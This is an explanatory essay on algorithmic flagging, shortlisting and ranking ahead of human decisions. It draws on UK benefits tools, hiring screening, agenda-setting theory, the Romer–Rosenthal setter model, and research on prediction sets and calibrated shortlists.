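# When an algorithm chooses the options and a person decides: flagging, shortlisting and ranking

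## What does it mean for an algorithm to choose the options and a person to decide?

In many organisations, an algorithm narrows a large number of cases down to a few, and a person decides those few. A benefits agency scores every claim for risk and sends the riskiest to caseworkers. Recruiting software ranks applicants, and a recruiter interviews people from the top of the list. A hospital's system orders waiting patients by estimated urgency, and clinicians see them in that order. The algorithm, which may be a trained statistical model or a handful of fixed rules, processes every case, while the person sees only some. Organisations generally describe the resulting decisions as human ones. This is usually fair for the cases that reached a person, but it leaves out how those cases were selected and what happened to the rest.

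### The pool, the score and the cut-off

The process starts with a *pool* of all the cases, people or options that someone could have considered. An algorithm gives each member of the pool a score, such as the estimated probability that a claim is fraudulent, and a cut-off on the score determines which members the human decision-maker sees. Those members are the *option set*. These steps form the *selection stage*. In the *decision stage*, the decision-maker chooses among the cases in the option set or rules on each in turn.

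Recruiters use the word "selection" differently. *Designing Human-AI Systems* (2024), a study of AI in hiring, divides recruitment into sourcing, screening, interviewing and selection, where "selection" means the final hiring decision. The selection stage of the two-stage structure is what recruiters call screening, which determines who gets an interview.

Organisations split the work because information is expensive to collect. *The Price of Local Fairness in Multistage Selection* (2019), a theoretical paper, models a selection process with any number of stages. The selector starts with a few features of every candidate, picks some candidates, learns more about only those, and picks again. The selector doesn't know whether a candidate is "good" for the purpose until the end. So in a two-stage system, the algorithm typically works with a little data about everyone, and the person works with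 more data about a few. The facts that would show that a case was wrongly left out are often collected only if the case is selected. Researchers call the resulting gap in the data *selective labels*.

In theory, the cut-off depends on how bad it is to miss a case compared with reviewing one unnecessarily, but in practice staff numbers often determine it. *Imbalanced Classification under Capacity Constraints* (2026) describes a common method: rank everything by score, then set the threshold so that the flagged cases make up no more than a fixed share of the population. The paper also criticises this method, because a model trained for a different objective may not produce the best ordering for a team that can act on only a few cases. In the paper's experiments, a classifier that took the limit into account during training did better.

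*Operationalizing Fairness* (2026) used three datasets to simulate how often such a limit determines the cut-off. A threshold set without any limit caught 98 to 99% of the cases sought, but it produced about four times as many interventions as the budget allowed. In 80.8% of 9,000 simulated cases, the budget set the cut-off instead of the preferred threshold. A looser budget would have given a lower percentage, so the figure can't be applied to any particular agency. The same mechanism applies, however, wherever *capacity*, the number of cases that people have time to examine, is short. The last case above the cut-off and the first case below it may have almost the same score, and the lower one goes unexamined because the organisation has run out of staff, not because anyone has judged it to be sound.

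### Flags, shortlists and rankings

A *flag* marks a case for closer attention, usually for suspected fraud, error or danger, but does not decide it. In 2026 the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), the ministry that runs state benefits, required banks to flag accounts whose holders might have too much in savings or have spent too long abroad. *Government unleashes £1.2 billion crackdown as part of anti-fraud drive*, DWP's announcement, stresses that "a flag does not indicate fraud or wrongdoing". A flagged claimant may face further enquiries. Most unflagged claimants benefit from being spared these, but one whose payment is too low loses a chance of having someone notice.

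A *shortlist* is a subset of the pool that goes forward as candidates for a benefit, such as a job interview, while the rest are rejected. In *Shortlisting*, Elkind, Han and Xia (2026) distinguish the shortlisters, who prepare the list, from the agents, who make the final choice from it, and note that an AI system can be a shortlister. In one of their examples, people fill both roles. Residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, vote on how to spend part of a public budget, but volunteers first cut more than 1,000 proposals to about 20, and residents cannot vote for the rest. How much the voters decide depends on the length of the list. Elkind and colleagues observe that the shortlisters make the whole decision if the list has exactly as many projects as there are winners, and do no shortlisting if it includes the entire pool.

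A *ranking* orders the pool by score without removing anyone, and a person usually works down from the top. A *triage queue* is a waiting list ordered by estimated urgency, so a low-ranked patient waits longer, which may do them no harm or a great deal.

A ranking can also turn into a shortlist without anyone intending it. *The Initial Screening Order Problem* (2023) draws on work with the human resources department of a large European company, where an officer reduces the applicants for each job to a smaller set of suitable ones. The researchers found that some searches covered the full pool and others only part of it. The hiring platform could sort profiles only by a few fields, such as the applicant's last name. Screeners mainly wanted people who met a set of minimum requirements, and cared less about the order among those they picked. A screener with that aim can stop once enough applicants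 qualify, so when profiles are sorted by last name, applicants can miss out on an interview because of where their name falls in the alphabet.

### Hard and soft selection

Selection is *hard* when the person deciding cannot reach the rest of the pool, and *soft* when the person can reach it but doing so takes time. The voters in Cambridge face hard selection.

DWP's *Urgent Journal Messages* is a public record of a tool that makes a soft selection. The tool works in the online accounts of people who claim Universal Credit, a benefit for people on low incomes or out of work, and processes about 2 million messages to case managers a month. It estimates the probability that a message signals a risk of harm by weighting certain words and phrases in it, and marks the message as urgent if the result passes a threshold. Case managers see urgent messages in red. They can add or remove a flag, and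 they still read the unflagged messages as part of their ordinary work, so an emergency that the model misses still gets a reply, but later. The same model with the same threshold would make a hard selection if nobody had the job of reading the unflagged messages.

The difference between soft and hard selection therefore depends more on how people work than on the software. A recruiter with one afternoon to review a ranked list of 3,000 profiles can open any of them, but will open perhaps a few dozen. This is formally soft selection, but it excludes the applicant ranked 2,500th as effectively as hard selection would.

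Some decision aids have no selection stage, so a person decides every case. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examined a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a call worker decides whether to open an investigation for each referral. The worker saw a risk score for 92.5% of referrals; the tool showed none where it had too little information. The score may well sway the worker, who also needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss a referral if its score for placement outside the home was 18 or higher.

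### Who gets a human decision

When an algorithm selects which cases a person will decide, its output has a different effect on the cases it selects and the cases it leaves out. For the selected cases, the output is a suggestion. A caseworker can open a flagged claim, find nothing wrong and close it. Departing from the algorithm's suggestion in this way is called an *override*. For the cases left out, the output is often final, even though no person has ruled on them.

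DWP uses a machine-learning model to check requests for Universal Credit advances, which are early payments to people waiting for their first full payment. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a public record of December 2025, the model scores requests for fraud risk and refers the high-risk ones to an employee, who reviews the information and approves or declines them. The employee does not see the risk rating or learn that the model made the referral. This is a careful design, since a score that nobody sees cannot influence the review. DWP describes the safeguard as "always a human intervention and decision, with no automated decision making by the model". Yet the same record refers to requests that "are approved automatically". The two statements are consistent only if "decision" means what happens to a referred request.

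The department's fairness assessment of the system, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), reports a median payment delay of 0 days for requests that the model scored and no fraud control referred for review, compared with 1 day for requests that the model flagged and an employee then approved. DWP also sends staff a small random sample of the requests that the model rates as low risk to review, partly to find out what the model misses.

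Here the automatic outcome favours the claimant, who has the money the same day, whereas for a job applicant it is a rejection. In either setting, a promise of human review can be true even if only the people selected get one. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reports on a 2026 trial of a model that picks benefit claims for review, and DWP's assurance about that trial likewise applies to "cases selected for targeted case review".

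In *Is That Your Final Decision?*, an article on the European Union's restrictions on solely automated decisions, Binns and Veale (2021) point out that a process with generally adequate human input can still be fully automated for some of the people in it. They add that an early automated step can "foreclose downstream outcomes despite human input". Mireille Hildebrandt, who reviewed the article for Jotwell in 2022, thought its most significant point might be that the law applies to the final decision without accounting for how earlier automated steps shape the choices open to whoever makes it.

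No one looked at the particular facts of the omitted cases. Managers did decide about them as a group when they adopted the model, set the threshold and fixed the number of staff, and this matters for who should answer for the results. But people set the rules of every automated system in advance, so those decisions do not distinguish the omitted cases from cases decided automatically.

### An invented example

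In this invented example, a benefits agency has 10,000 claims, 500 of which contain an error that makes it pay the wrong amount. Staff have time to review 400. An algorithm scores all 10,000 claims and passes the 400 with the highest scores to the staff. Of these, 100 contain an error.

| | Error | No error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the option set | 100 | 300 | 400 |
| Left out | 400 | 9,200 | 9,600 |
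| Pool | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

Two measures describe how well the algorithm has selected. *Precision* is the share of selected cases that turn out to be of the kind sought. *Recall* is the share of all cases of that kind that the algorithm selects. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) defines both for the top $R$ cases of a ranking, where $R$ is the number that resources allow:

$$\text{precision at } R = \frac{\text{errors in the top } R}{R} = \frac{100}{400} = 25\%$$

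$$\text{recall at } R = \frac{\text{errors in the top } R}{\text{all errors}} = \frac{100}{500} = 20\%$$

With $R$ fixed, precision and recall determine each other, because recall equals precision times $R$ divided by the number of errors in the pool. Capacity also limits recall. Even a perfect algorithm, which selected only claims with errors, would find only 400 of the 500.

Overall accuracy, the share of all claims that are correctly selected or correctly left out, is a poor guide here. The algorithm selects 100 wrong claims and leaves out 9,200 sound ones, so its accuracy is 93%, while selecting no claims would give an accuracy of 95%.

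A random sample is a better comparison. If the agency drew 400 claims at random, about 20 (5%) would contain an error, and the number would seldom fall below 12 or rise above 28. The algorithm's 400 claims contain five times as many errors as the expected 20. By this measure, the invented algorithm is rather good compared with DWP's advances model, which DWP found to be 2.9 times as effective as a stratified random sample at identifying fraudulent requests.

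Precision and recall can also differ widely. DWP reports that the urgent-message tool had a precision of 15.3% and a recall of 79.7% in 2024, so most flags were false alarms, but the tool flagged about four in five urgent messages. A low threshold makes much more sense when checking a flag means reading a message than when it means reviewing a whole claim. The recall figure may be too high, because the agents who labelled the data had flagged only messages containing particular key words, so urgent messages without those words could count as non-urgent.

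In the invented agency, the staff review their 400 claims. They correct 90 of the 100 wrong payments, overlook 10, and leave the 300 correct claims unchanged. The other 400 wrong payments are among the 9,600 claims that nobody opened.

People made all 90 corrections, but they did not choose whom to examine, so it is not obvious whose work the corrections are. The same difficulty arises with real figures. In *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, a letter to Parliament, the department's most senior official (Schofield, 2025) credited the advances model with having "directly saved" less than £5 million over three years. The model had identified around 7,000 high-risk requests, and a DWP agent had reviewed and rejected each one. The invented agency could describe its 90 corrected payments in the same way.

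## Why can choosing the options matter as much as choosing among them?

In the 1960s, American political scientists trying to work out who runs a city argued about a problem much like that of the 90 corrected payments. Some studied who got their way when the city made a decision. Others objected that this ignores whoever determines which matters come up for decision at all, a form of power that political scientists call agenda control or agenda-setting. Media scholars use "agenda-setting" differently, to mean the effect of news coverage on which issues the public thinks important.

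### Counting who prevails

In *Who Governs?* (1961), the political scientist Robert Dahl studied New Haven, Connecticut, where wealth was very unequal. The fifty largest property owners, mostly companies, held nearly a third of the assessed value of the city's real estate. Earlier studies of Muncie and Atlanta had concluded that a rich elite ran those cities behind the scenes. Dahl looked for evidence in actual decisions about party nominations, public education and urban redevelopment. He counted people as having direct influence if they successfully initiated or vetoed proposals.

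Only a few people did so, but they did not form a single ruling group. Different sets of leaders drew on different resources, such as money, public office or popularity with voters. Dahl rejected the idea of a hidden elite, partly because none of the fifty prominent citizens interviewed for the study had hinted at one.

Other researchers can check a count of this kind against the record. Dahl complained in an earlier critique that theories of a ruling elite can't be checked this way. If a city's visible leaders turn out not to be an elite, a believer can suppose that a hidden group controls them, and if that group turns out not to be an elite either, that another group controls it.

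Dahl did not think his count captured everything. Voters influence elected leaders indirectly, because leaders consider what voters will accept, but leaders also shape what voters want. He thought the direct evidence then available probably could not settle how much each influenced the other.

In the invented benefits agency, a count in Dahl's manner would cover the 400 claims that staff reviewed. It might treat the 90 corrections as the algorithm's successful proposals and the 310 unchanged claims as staff vetoes. The staff would look dominant. The count would omit the other 9,600 claims, because nobody proposed anything about them.

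### Matters that never come up

In *Decisions and Nondecisions*, Bachrach and Baratz (1963) repeated their 1962 argument that studies of actual decisions miss one "face" of power. Powerful people can also limit decisions to "safe" issues by influencing a community's values, institutions and procedures, which they called nondecision-making. They distinguished this from deciding not to act. A council that debates a new school and votes it down has made a decision, which Dahl's method would record, whereas in a nondecision a grievance never becomes an issue.

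Bachrach and Baratz took their example from Vidich and Bensman's study of a small town, "Springdale". The town's school administrators had serious grievances but kept them to themselves. Rural values dominated the town, it settled every issue by unanimous vote, and few of its leaders were professionals. Nobody ruled against the administrators, but they could see that speaking up would get them nowhere. Bachrach and Baratz thought leaders could keep such a situation going without being aware of it.

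They also anticipated the objection that nobody can observe a nondecision because it is a non-event. They answered that a researcher can observe the grievance and the rules and values that suppress it, but they conceded that their framework as a whole was harder to apply than Dahl's.

Dahl's side, known as the pluralists, objected to the new theory. Merelman (1968), in *On the Neo-Elitist Critique of Community Power*, wrote that the pluralist method had seemed to win the earlier argument because it studied actual behaviour and turned up evidence. He saw the new theory as an attempt to prop up the old belief in elites. Wolfinger (1971), in *Nondecisions and the Study of Local Politics*, objected that no scholar, including the inventors of the concept, had done empirical research explicitly on nondecisions. He argued that the data were hard or impossible to get, and that even the obtainable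 data did not support sensible conclusions. *Nondecisions and Power* (1975) likewise found that Bachrach and Baratz's approach did not help empirical analysis and drew attention to the small details of political action.

This is a serious objection. Many complaints never reach a council because few people share them, and a researcher needs some way to tell these from complaints that the powerful have kept down. There is also no list of everything that might have come up, so nobody can say what share did. But these difficulties don't show that agenda control has little effect. Both sides accepted that a count of decisions leaves some influence out, and they disagreed mostly about whether anyone could measure it. A researcher who leaves that influence out of the total is in effect counting it as zero, and there was no evidence for that figure either.

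### A proposer, a voter and a fallback

Another approach is to work out how much agenda control could achieve under stated assumptions. In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) modelled a public body, the *setter*, that alone can propose a budget, which residents can only accept or reject. If they reject it, spending goes to the *status quo*, a fallback that the law fixes in advance, such as last year's budget or nothing at all. The setter knows what the residents want and would like to spend as much as possible.

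Suppose a voter's ideal level of spending is 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, and she minds a shortfall as much as an equal excess. The status quo is 20, so she will accept anything within 30 of her ideal, from 20 to 80. (At exactly 80 she is indifferent, and the model assumes that an indifferent voter says yes.) A setter who wants 100 proposes 80 and gets it. If the status quo were 45, she would accept only 45 to 55, and the setter would get 55.

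For a status quo $q$ between 0 and 50, the outcome is

$$50 + (50 - q) = 100 - q$$

| Status quo | What the voter accepts | What the setter obtains |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 100 | 100 |
| 20 | 20 to 80 | 80 |
| 45 | 45 to 55 | 55 |
| 60 | 40 to 60 | 60 |

In the last row the setter does best by leaving things as they are, since the voter would refuse any increase.

The voter has full information and is free to refuse, but she still gets 80 when she wants 50, and is no better off than if she had voted no. She would have chosen 50 if someone else could have proposed it. A count of who prevailed would show one successful proposal and no veto whether the status quo was 20 or 45, although the setter's proposal put spending 30 points from the voter's ideal in the first case and 5 in the second.

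Romer and Rosenthal assume only that each voter's satisfaction rises to a single peak and then falls, not that it is symmetric as in this example. They conclude that voters can lose by gaining more control. If the law lets the public body spend 45 without a vote, the outcome in the example is 55. If voters insist on approving everything above 20, the outcome rises to 80, because rejecting the proposal would now leave spending at 20 instead of 45.

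In one example, a highway department must demolish an old bridge to build a new one. The worse the old bridge, the more expensive a replacement the department can get voters to approve. If the old bridge is bad enough, every voter would prefer a cheaper new bridge to the one the majority approves. A proposed test of the model uses school budgets in Oregon, where the amount a district could raise without a vote depended on a figure from 1916. The model predicts that, other things being equal, districts with a lower 1916 figure would later spend more.

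These results depend on strong assumptions. In a later essay, *The Setter Model*, Rosenthal acknowledged that the model puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on politics. For example, it allows only one vote. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) lets the setter make a series of proposals, each adapted to the policy that earlier votes left in place. Even if voters look ahead, the setter gets her favourite outcome whatever the original status quo. The result requires a rich set of possible policies, such as the ways of dividing money among several groups. It fails on the single scale above, where a voter would refuse any change from a status quo of 50.

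### From one proposal to a list

A recruiter with a shortlist of ten has more freedom than a voter with one proposal. The setter's power in Romer and Rosenthal's model comes from the lack of competing proposals, and a shortlist provides some. If the voter in the example could choose from 20, 50 and 80, she would take 50 and the setter would lose the advantage. But if the list contained 78, 79 and 80, she would take 78, which is hardly better for her than a single proposal of 80. A long list of near-identical options therefore leaves the person with little choice. How many of the available items a person should see depends on how well the algorithm and the person each judge them.

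The fallback also matters for lists. A recruiter who dislikes a shortlist might leave the post vacant, ask for another list or, if the selection is soft, search the pool herself. If she needs someone by Monday, she will accept a weaker shortlist than she would with a month to spare. The same shortlist can therefore have a larger effect in a busy office than in one with time to look further.

Flags fit the model less well. A caseworker can close a flagged claim with little effort, but closing it does not put another claim up for review. Even if staff at the invented agency overrode all 400 flags, the 400 wrong payments among the unflagged claims would remain.

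An algorithm's selection can also have a larger unnoticed effect than a setter's proposal. The voter knows that she would prefer 50 and that nobody has proposed it, so she has something to complain about. A recruiter who never sees a good applicant doesn't know what she has missed, and may be happy with the list.

### Whose power does the selection express?

The setter in the model wants 100, while an algorithm that sorts claims by estimated risk may want nothing. Bachrach and Baratz define power as a relation between people, in which one person complies with another's wishes for fear of a sanction. An algorithm does not fit this definition, although a manager who penalises staff for overriding it might. It is clearer to say that the algorithm's selection has effects, and to look for power among the people who chose how it works, including at least the target it predicts, the data it uses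 and the cut-off.

Suppose that the invented agency's 500 wrong payments include some that are too low, and that managers train the algorithm to find only overpayments. Underpaid claimants will then tend to get low scores, and staff will seldom see their claims, even though no caseworker has refused to help them. If the managers discussed underpayments and decided to leave them out of the target, a researcher using Dahl's method would find that decision, provided they studied the managers' meeting and not just the caseworkers' files. If nobody raised the subject, the case is closer to Springdale.

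An algorithm that learns from past investigations learns partly from the habits of earlier caseworkers, who may have left long ago, about whom to investigate. The budget often determines the cut-off, so whoever sets the budget also influences which claims staff see. If the agency had money for 800 reviews, its staff would see twice as many claims without any change to the algorithm.

Selection can also skew the results unintentionally. The European company whose hiring platform sorted profiles by last name presumably did not mean to favour people near the start of the alphabet. The setter model's prediction of which way the outcome will move depends on the assumption that the setter has an aim. Without one, there is no reason to expect the outcome to move towards 100, and the exact figures of 80 and 55 do not apply. The comparison with the setter is much closer when the operator has an aim,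 as a job platform would if employers paid it to promote certain vacancies.

How often people accept an algorithm's suggestions doesn't show how much it influences their decisions. Bachrach and Baratz make a similar point about presidents. A president who sends Congress only the bills that it is likely to pass will win every vote, but this doesn't show that he has power over Congress. Similarly, a recruiter may nearly always accept lists from an algorithm trained to predict whom she will interview, and much of the influence is then her own. Yet the setter who proposes 80 also wins every vote by anticipating the voter's reaction, and she changes spending a lot. To tell these cases apart, one has to ask what the person would have chosen from a different set of options, which is the comparison that numerical measures of influence are meant to make.

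### What the system can record

Wolfinger's complaint about unobtainable data applies less to algorithms. Political leaders seldom keep a list of the proposals they never made, and nobody could test whether Springdale's school administrators would have spoken up under different voting customs. But an agency can store the score of every claim that fell below the cut-off and work out who would have been selected with a different threshold or target. It can also have staff review a random sample of the claims left out, as DWP does with requests for advances that its model rates as low risk.

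Records help only if the agency keeps them and lets someone examine them. Even a complete log leaves the problem of selective labels, because no one can tell from a rejected applicant's score how well she would have done the job.

The log also omits people who never entered the pool. Someone who doesn't apply for a job because she expects the software to reject her never gets a score. She is in much the same position as Springdale's school administrators, and the pluralists' objection still largely applies here. A researcher who wanted to count such people would have to find them, then work out which of them stayed away because of the algorithm and which did not want the job.

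## When does narrowing the options improve the decision?

The setter in Romer and Rosenthal's model limits the voter's options to get something the voter does not want. In many workplaces, though, the people who build a selection system and the people who use it want much the same thing, such as the right diagnosis. Narrowing can then help the person who decides by removing wrong options she might have chosen, but it can also remove the right one. Whether she gains on balance depends mainly on how much her mistakes differ from the algorithm's and how many options she gets.

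### Passing on k of n items

In *When Are Two Lists Better than One?*, Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias (2023) model an algorithm that passes $k$ of $n$ items to a person, who picks one. Both try to find the best item. In the main example, a doctor labels a medical record. She has talked to the patient, while the algorithm has learned from a great deal of data, so the two will often rank the possible labels differently. This is hard selection, because the person cannot choose an item that the algorithm leaves out. The algorithm decides alone when $k = 1$, and the person decides alone when $k = n$.

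To describe the errors, Donahue and colleagues mostly use the Mallows model, a standard probability distribution over rankings. It starts from the correct order and makes a ranking less likely the more pairs of items it puts the wrong way round. Each such pair is an *inversion*. A ranking $\pi$ with $d(\pi)$ inversions has the probability

$$P(\pi) = \frac{e^{-\varphi\, d(\pi)}}{Z}$$

where $\varphi > 0$ is the accuracy parameter and $Z$ is the sum of $e^{-\varphi\, d}$ over all possible rankings, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each further inversion multiplies the probability by $q = e^{-\varphi}$. If $\varphi$ is close to 0, all rankings are almost equally likely, and if it is large, the correct one nearly always comes out.

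Suppose there are three items, A, B and C, in descending order of quality, and both parties have $q = 0.5$.

| Ranking | Inversions | Weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 1 | 8/21 |
| A, C, B | 1 | 0.5 | 4/21 |
| B, A, C | 1 | 0.5 | 4/21 |
| B, C, A | 2 | 0.25 | 2/21 |
| C, A, B | 2 | 0.25 | 2/21 |
| C, B, A | 3 | 0.125 | 1/21 |

The weights add up to $Z = 2.625$, and dividing each weight by $Z$ gives its probability. Either party alone picks A if it ranks A first, which happens with probability 8/21 + 4/21 = 12/21, or 57.1%.

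Now the algorithm passes on its top two items. The person forms her own ranking independently and picks whichever of the two she ranks higher. She prefers A to B in the rankings ABC, ACB and CAB, which together have probability 14/21, and she prefers A to C with probability 16/21.

| Pair passed on | Probability of this pair | Chance that she picks A from it | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 12/21 | 14/21 | 168/441 |
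| A and C | 6/21 | 16/21 | 96/441 |
| B and C | 3/21 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | | 264/441 |

Together they pick A with a probability of 264/441, or 59.9%, which is 2.7 percentage points better than either manages alone.

This small gain is the net result of much larger changes in what the person picks. The algorithm leaves out her first choice in 24.5% of cases. In 8.2% of all cases that choice was A, so her new choice must be wrong. In 10.9% it was B or C and she switches to A, and in the remaining 5.4% she switches from one wrong item to the other.

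Donahue and colleagues prove that, in the Mallows model, a shortlist of exactly two items always helps if the algorithm and the person are equally accurate and rank independently. They find the same pattern in simulations with another model, in which each sees the value of every item with some random error.

### Unequal accuracy and shared errors

If one party is more accurate than the other, the joint result depends on which one it is. Suppose the better one has $q = 0.4$ and picks A 64.1% of the time on its own, while the other stays at 57.1%. If the person is the better one, the two together pick A 64.4% of the time, slightly more often than she does alone. If the algorithm is the better one, they pick A only 62.3% of the time, less often than the algorithm does alone.

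This is because the algorithm only has to get A into the top two. A fairly good algorithm already does this most of the time, so improving it further adds little, whereas the person's accuracy matters every time A reaches her. For three items with two passed on, Donahue and colleagues show that the pair always does better with the more accurate party choosing last. In that setting, if an algorithm outperforms the staff, having it shortlist for them is the worse order. Adding a person to choose from its shortlist can still improve on the algorithm alone, but only if she is very nearly as accurate.

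The benefit also depends on the algorithm and the person making independent errors. If the algorithm displays its items in order, the person may be drawn towards that order, which is called *anchoring*. In the model's most extreme version, her rankings scatter around the algorithm's order instead of the correct one. In the example, she picks A if the algorithm ranks it first (probability 12/21) and she keeps the top two items in order (14/21), or if the algorithm ranks it second (6/21) and she reverses them (7/21). Together they pick A with probability 210/441, or 47.6%, which is below the 57.1% that either would achieve alone.

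An anchored person in this sense makes errors of her own but no longer contributes any knowledge, so she does worse than someone who copies the algorithm and matches its 57.1%. Donahue and colleagues prove that under full anchoring a list of two or more items always gives a worse result than the algorithm alone, however accurate the person is. In their simulations with five items and partial anchoring, the combination could still help if the anchoring was weak or the list short. They point out that the person and the algorithm can also make the same errors because they rely on the same information, which an unordered display would not fix. Measuring how strongly real people anchor requires experiments.

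### Prediction sets

In the model, $k$ is the same for every case. An algorithm could instead offer one option when it is confident and several when it is not. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) tested such a system by asking people to identify what a distorted photograph showed. An image classifier narrowed the 16 possible labels, such as "bear", "clock" and "truck", to a *prediction set*.

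A method called conformal prediction builds the set so that it contains the right answer with a chosen probability, say 90%. It works as follows:

1. Set aside some cases with known answers. The study used 120 images.
2. For each, take the probability that the classifier gave to the right answer and subtract it from 1. A high score means that the classifier did badly on that image.
3. Sort the scores and find the one about 90% of the way up. With 120 images, a small correction for sample size makes this the 109th lowest.
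4. For a new image, calculate the same score for every label and include each label whose score is no higher than that mark.

If the mark were 0.85, for instance, the set would include every label the classifier gave a probability of at least 15%. A clear photograph might produce a set containing only "cat", while a poor one might produce "cat", "dog" and "bear". About 90% of the sets will contain the right answer if new images resemble those set aside. This guarantee is an average across images, so the sets can miss the right answer more often for some kinds of image than for others. A designer who wants 99% instead of 90% has to accept larger sets, which leave the person with a harder choice.

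The study collected 194,407 answers from 2,751 people recruited online. On their own, people were right 76.0% of the time and the classifier 84.8%. In the *strict* version of the system, people had to choose a label from the set. In the *lenient* version, they could also select "Other" and give any label they liked. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez compared the two versions over the range of possible settings, and the strict version was more accurate at every setting worth using.

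The lenient version lets people choose a label outside the set when the set is wrong, but they seldom did so successfully. There were fewer cases in which the set omitted the right label and the person found it anyway than cases in which the set contained the right label and the person gave a wrong one. This comparison doesn't fully isolate the harm from leaving the set, since some of the wrong answers will have come from inside it. The difference between the two versions is better evidence of that harm, at least for this task. The task involved only one collection of images, and the participants had no relevant expertise.

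In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets*, De Toni, Okati and colleagues (2024) prove that conformal sets generally don't maximize human accuracy. One possible reason is that some wrong options mislead people more than others. If people confuse dogs with bears but never with clocks, adding "bear" to a set containing "dog" does harm that adding "clock" doesn't. Finding the best sets is computationally intractable in general, but De Toni and colleagues give a simple step-by-step procedure that, for many models of how people choose, does at least as well as the conformal method.

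How much the size of a set matters depends on who uses it. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) compares two simulated users. One is an expert who recognises the right answer whenever she sees it, so all that matters for her is whether the set contains it. The other guesses at random from the set and does much better with a small one. Real users presumably fall between the two. *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts* (2025) extends the approach to several experts who each choose from a set.

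The largest recent experiment, reported in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025), tested the idea on a series of linked decisions. In it, 1,600 people played 16,000 rounds of a game in which a fire spreads across a grid of 100 forest tiles and the player puts out one burning tile at each step. An AI agent scored the burning tiles, and players could choose only among those whose scores were close enough to the best. At the best setting, players earned a reward 29.65% higher than people playing unaided and 2.31% higher than the AI agent playing alone. The reward is roughly minus the number of tiles lost, so players lost about 30% fewer tiles than unaided people and 2% fewer than the AI agent.

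The agent already far outplayed unaided people, so most of the 30% could have come from letting it play by itself. The human contribution is closer to the 2%, which was statistically significant but came from what Straitouri and colleagues call a toy game. It is still a real gain, and the fixed-length model would not have predicted it for a person working with a much better algorithm.

### What the person loses

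A strict system raises average accuracy but also prevents some people from giving a right answer. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) defines harm as a case where a person who would have been right alone is wrong with the system's help. In the three-item example, this happens in 8.2% of cases, even though the person is right more often overall.

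One way to estimate the harm from narrowing the options is to assume that anyone who can find the right answer in a large set could also find it in a smaller set that still contains it. Harm then occurs exactly when the person would have been right alone and the smaller set omits the right answer. Before putting the system into use, a designer can therefore estimate the rate of harm from people's unaided answers and choose a setting that keeps that rate below a limit. Nobody can test the assumption directly, because the same person can't judge the same image afresh both with and without the system. A weaker version, about average success rates, can be tested, but it gives only a range for the rate of harm.

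Using the image data, Straitouri and colleagues found some harm at every setting that restricted people's choices. Limiting harm to 1% of cases ruled out the most accurate settings. The method treats all wrong answers as equally bad and limits only the average harm, so the harm could still fall mostly on one group of patients or applicants.

Narrowing the options can also reduce the person's part in a decision without causing an error. When a set contains one label, the person has nothing to choose, but the record will still show that she gave the answer. In the wildfire game, a setting of 0 in effect limited the player to the agent's top-ranked tile, while a setting of 1 allowed every burning tile. The best results came at around 0.1. Accuracy therefore does not measure how much of a decision a person made, and the most accurate design may leave her little to decide.

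Few people would mind being held to the system's options when labelling photographs. But a doctor using a strict system might have to enter a diagnosis she believes is wrong, and then answer for it. The lenient version avoids this, with some loss of average accuracy. In the experiment, people and the classifier judged the same pictures, whereas a doctor who has spoken to the patient sometimes knows something the system doesn't. The loss may well be smaller in a hospital for that reason, though the image study can't show whether it is.

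### Shortlists with a guaranteed number of good candidates

Screening differs because the people who receive a shortlist usually examine everyone on it and may want several good candidates. In *Improving Screening Processes via Calibrated Subset Selection*, Wang, Joachims and Gomez Rodriguez (2022) start from the number of qualified candidates the list should contain, not the number of staff, and look for the shortest list that will contain that many on average.

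The method needs a scoring model and a sample of past candidates whose qualifications are known. For each possible cut-off, it calculates the share of past candidates who scored above the cut-off and were qualified. It then picks the highest cut-off at which this share is large enough, with a safety margin in case the sample is unrepresentative.

Suppose a pool has 100 applicants and the list should contain 5 qualified ones, or 5% of the pool. With 10,000 past candidates and a required confidence of 90%, the margin is

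$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.1)}{2 \times 10{,}000}} \approx 0.012$$

The qualified people who pass the cut-off must therefore make up 6.2% of past candidates instead of 5%. With only 1,000 past candidates, the margin rises to 0.039 and the requirement to 8.9%, so the list gets longer. Wang and colleagues tested their method in simulations with US Census data, in which "qualified" meant employed. As they made the scoring model less accurate, their method produced longer lists that still contained enough qualified people, while three common methods without such a guarantee produced lists with too few.

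The guarantee applies to the average over many pools, and no method based on realistic data can guarantee the same for each pool. Suppose the goal is to shortlist 5 qualified people on average, and that everyone in one pool of 100 is certainly qualified, while each person in another pool of 100 has a 5% chance of being qualified. The first pool needs a list of only 5, while the second needs all 100. A model that cannot distinguish the two kinds of people will give them all the same score and produce lists of the same expected length, so the list will be at least 47 people too long for the first pool or too short for the second. This can happen even if the model's probabilities are correct on average.

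Wang and colleagues also propose a version that sets a separate cut-off for each demographic group. If the data about a minority are sparse or the model judges its members poorly, the list includes more of them to compensate. The employer then has to review more people, but a single cut-off would leave qualified minority candidates off the list. An employer without the staff to review the extra people cannot keep the guarantee, and the method does not cover whom the employer finally picks.

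### Choosing which facts a person sees

An algorithm can also narrow what a person sees of a single case. In *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, Guo and Spiess (2026) model an algorithm that reads a whole case, such as a job application, and shows a manager only a few facts from it. A *naive* reader takes those facts at face value and guesses the rest. A *sophisticated* reader also considers why the algorithm chose those facts. If a tool always highlights a criminal record when there is one, she can infer that an applicant with no such highlight has no record.

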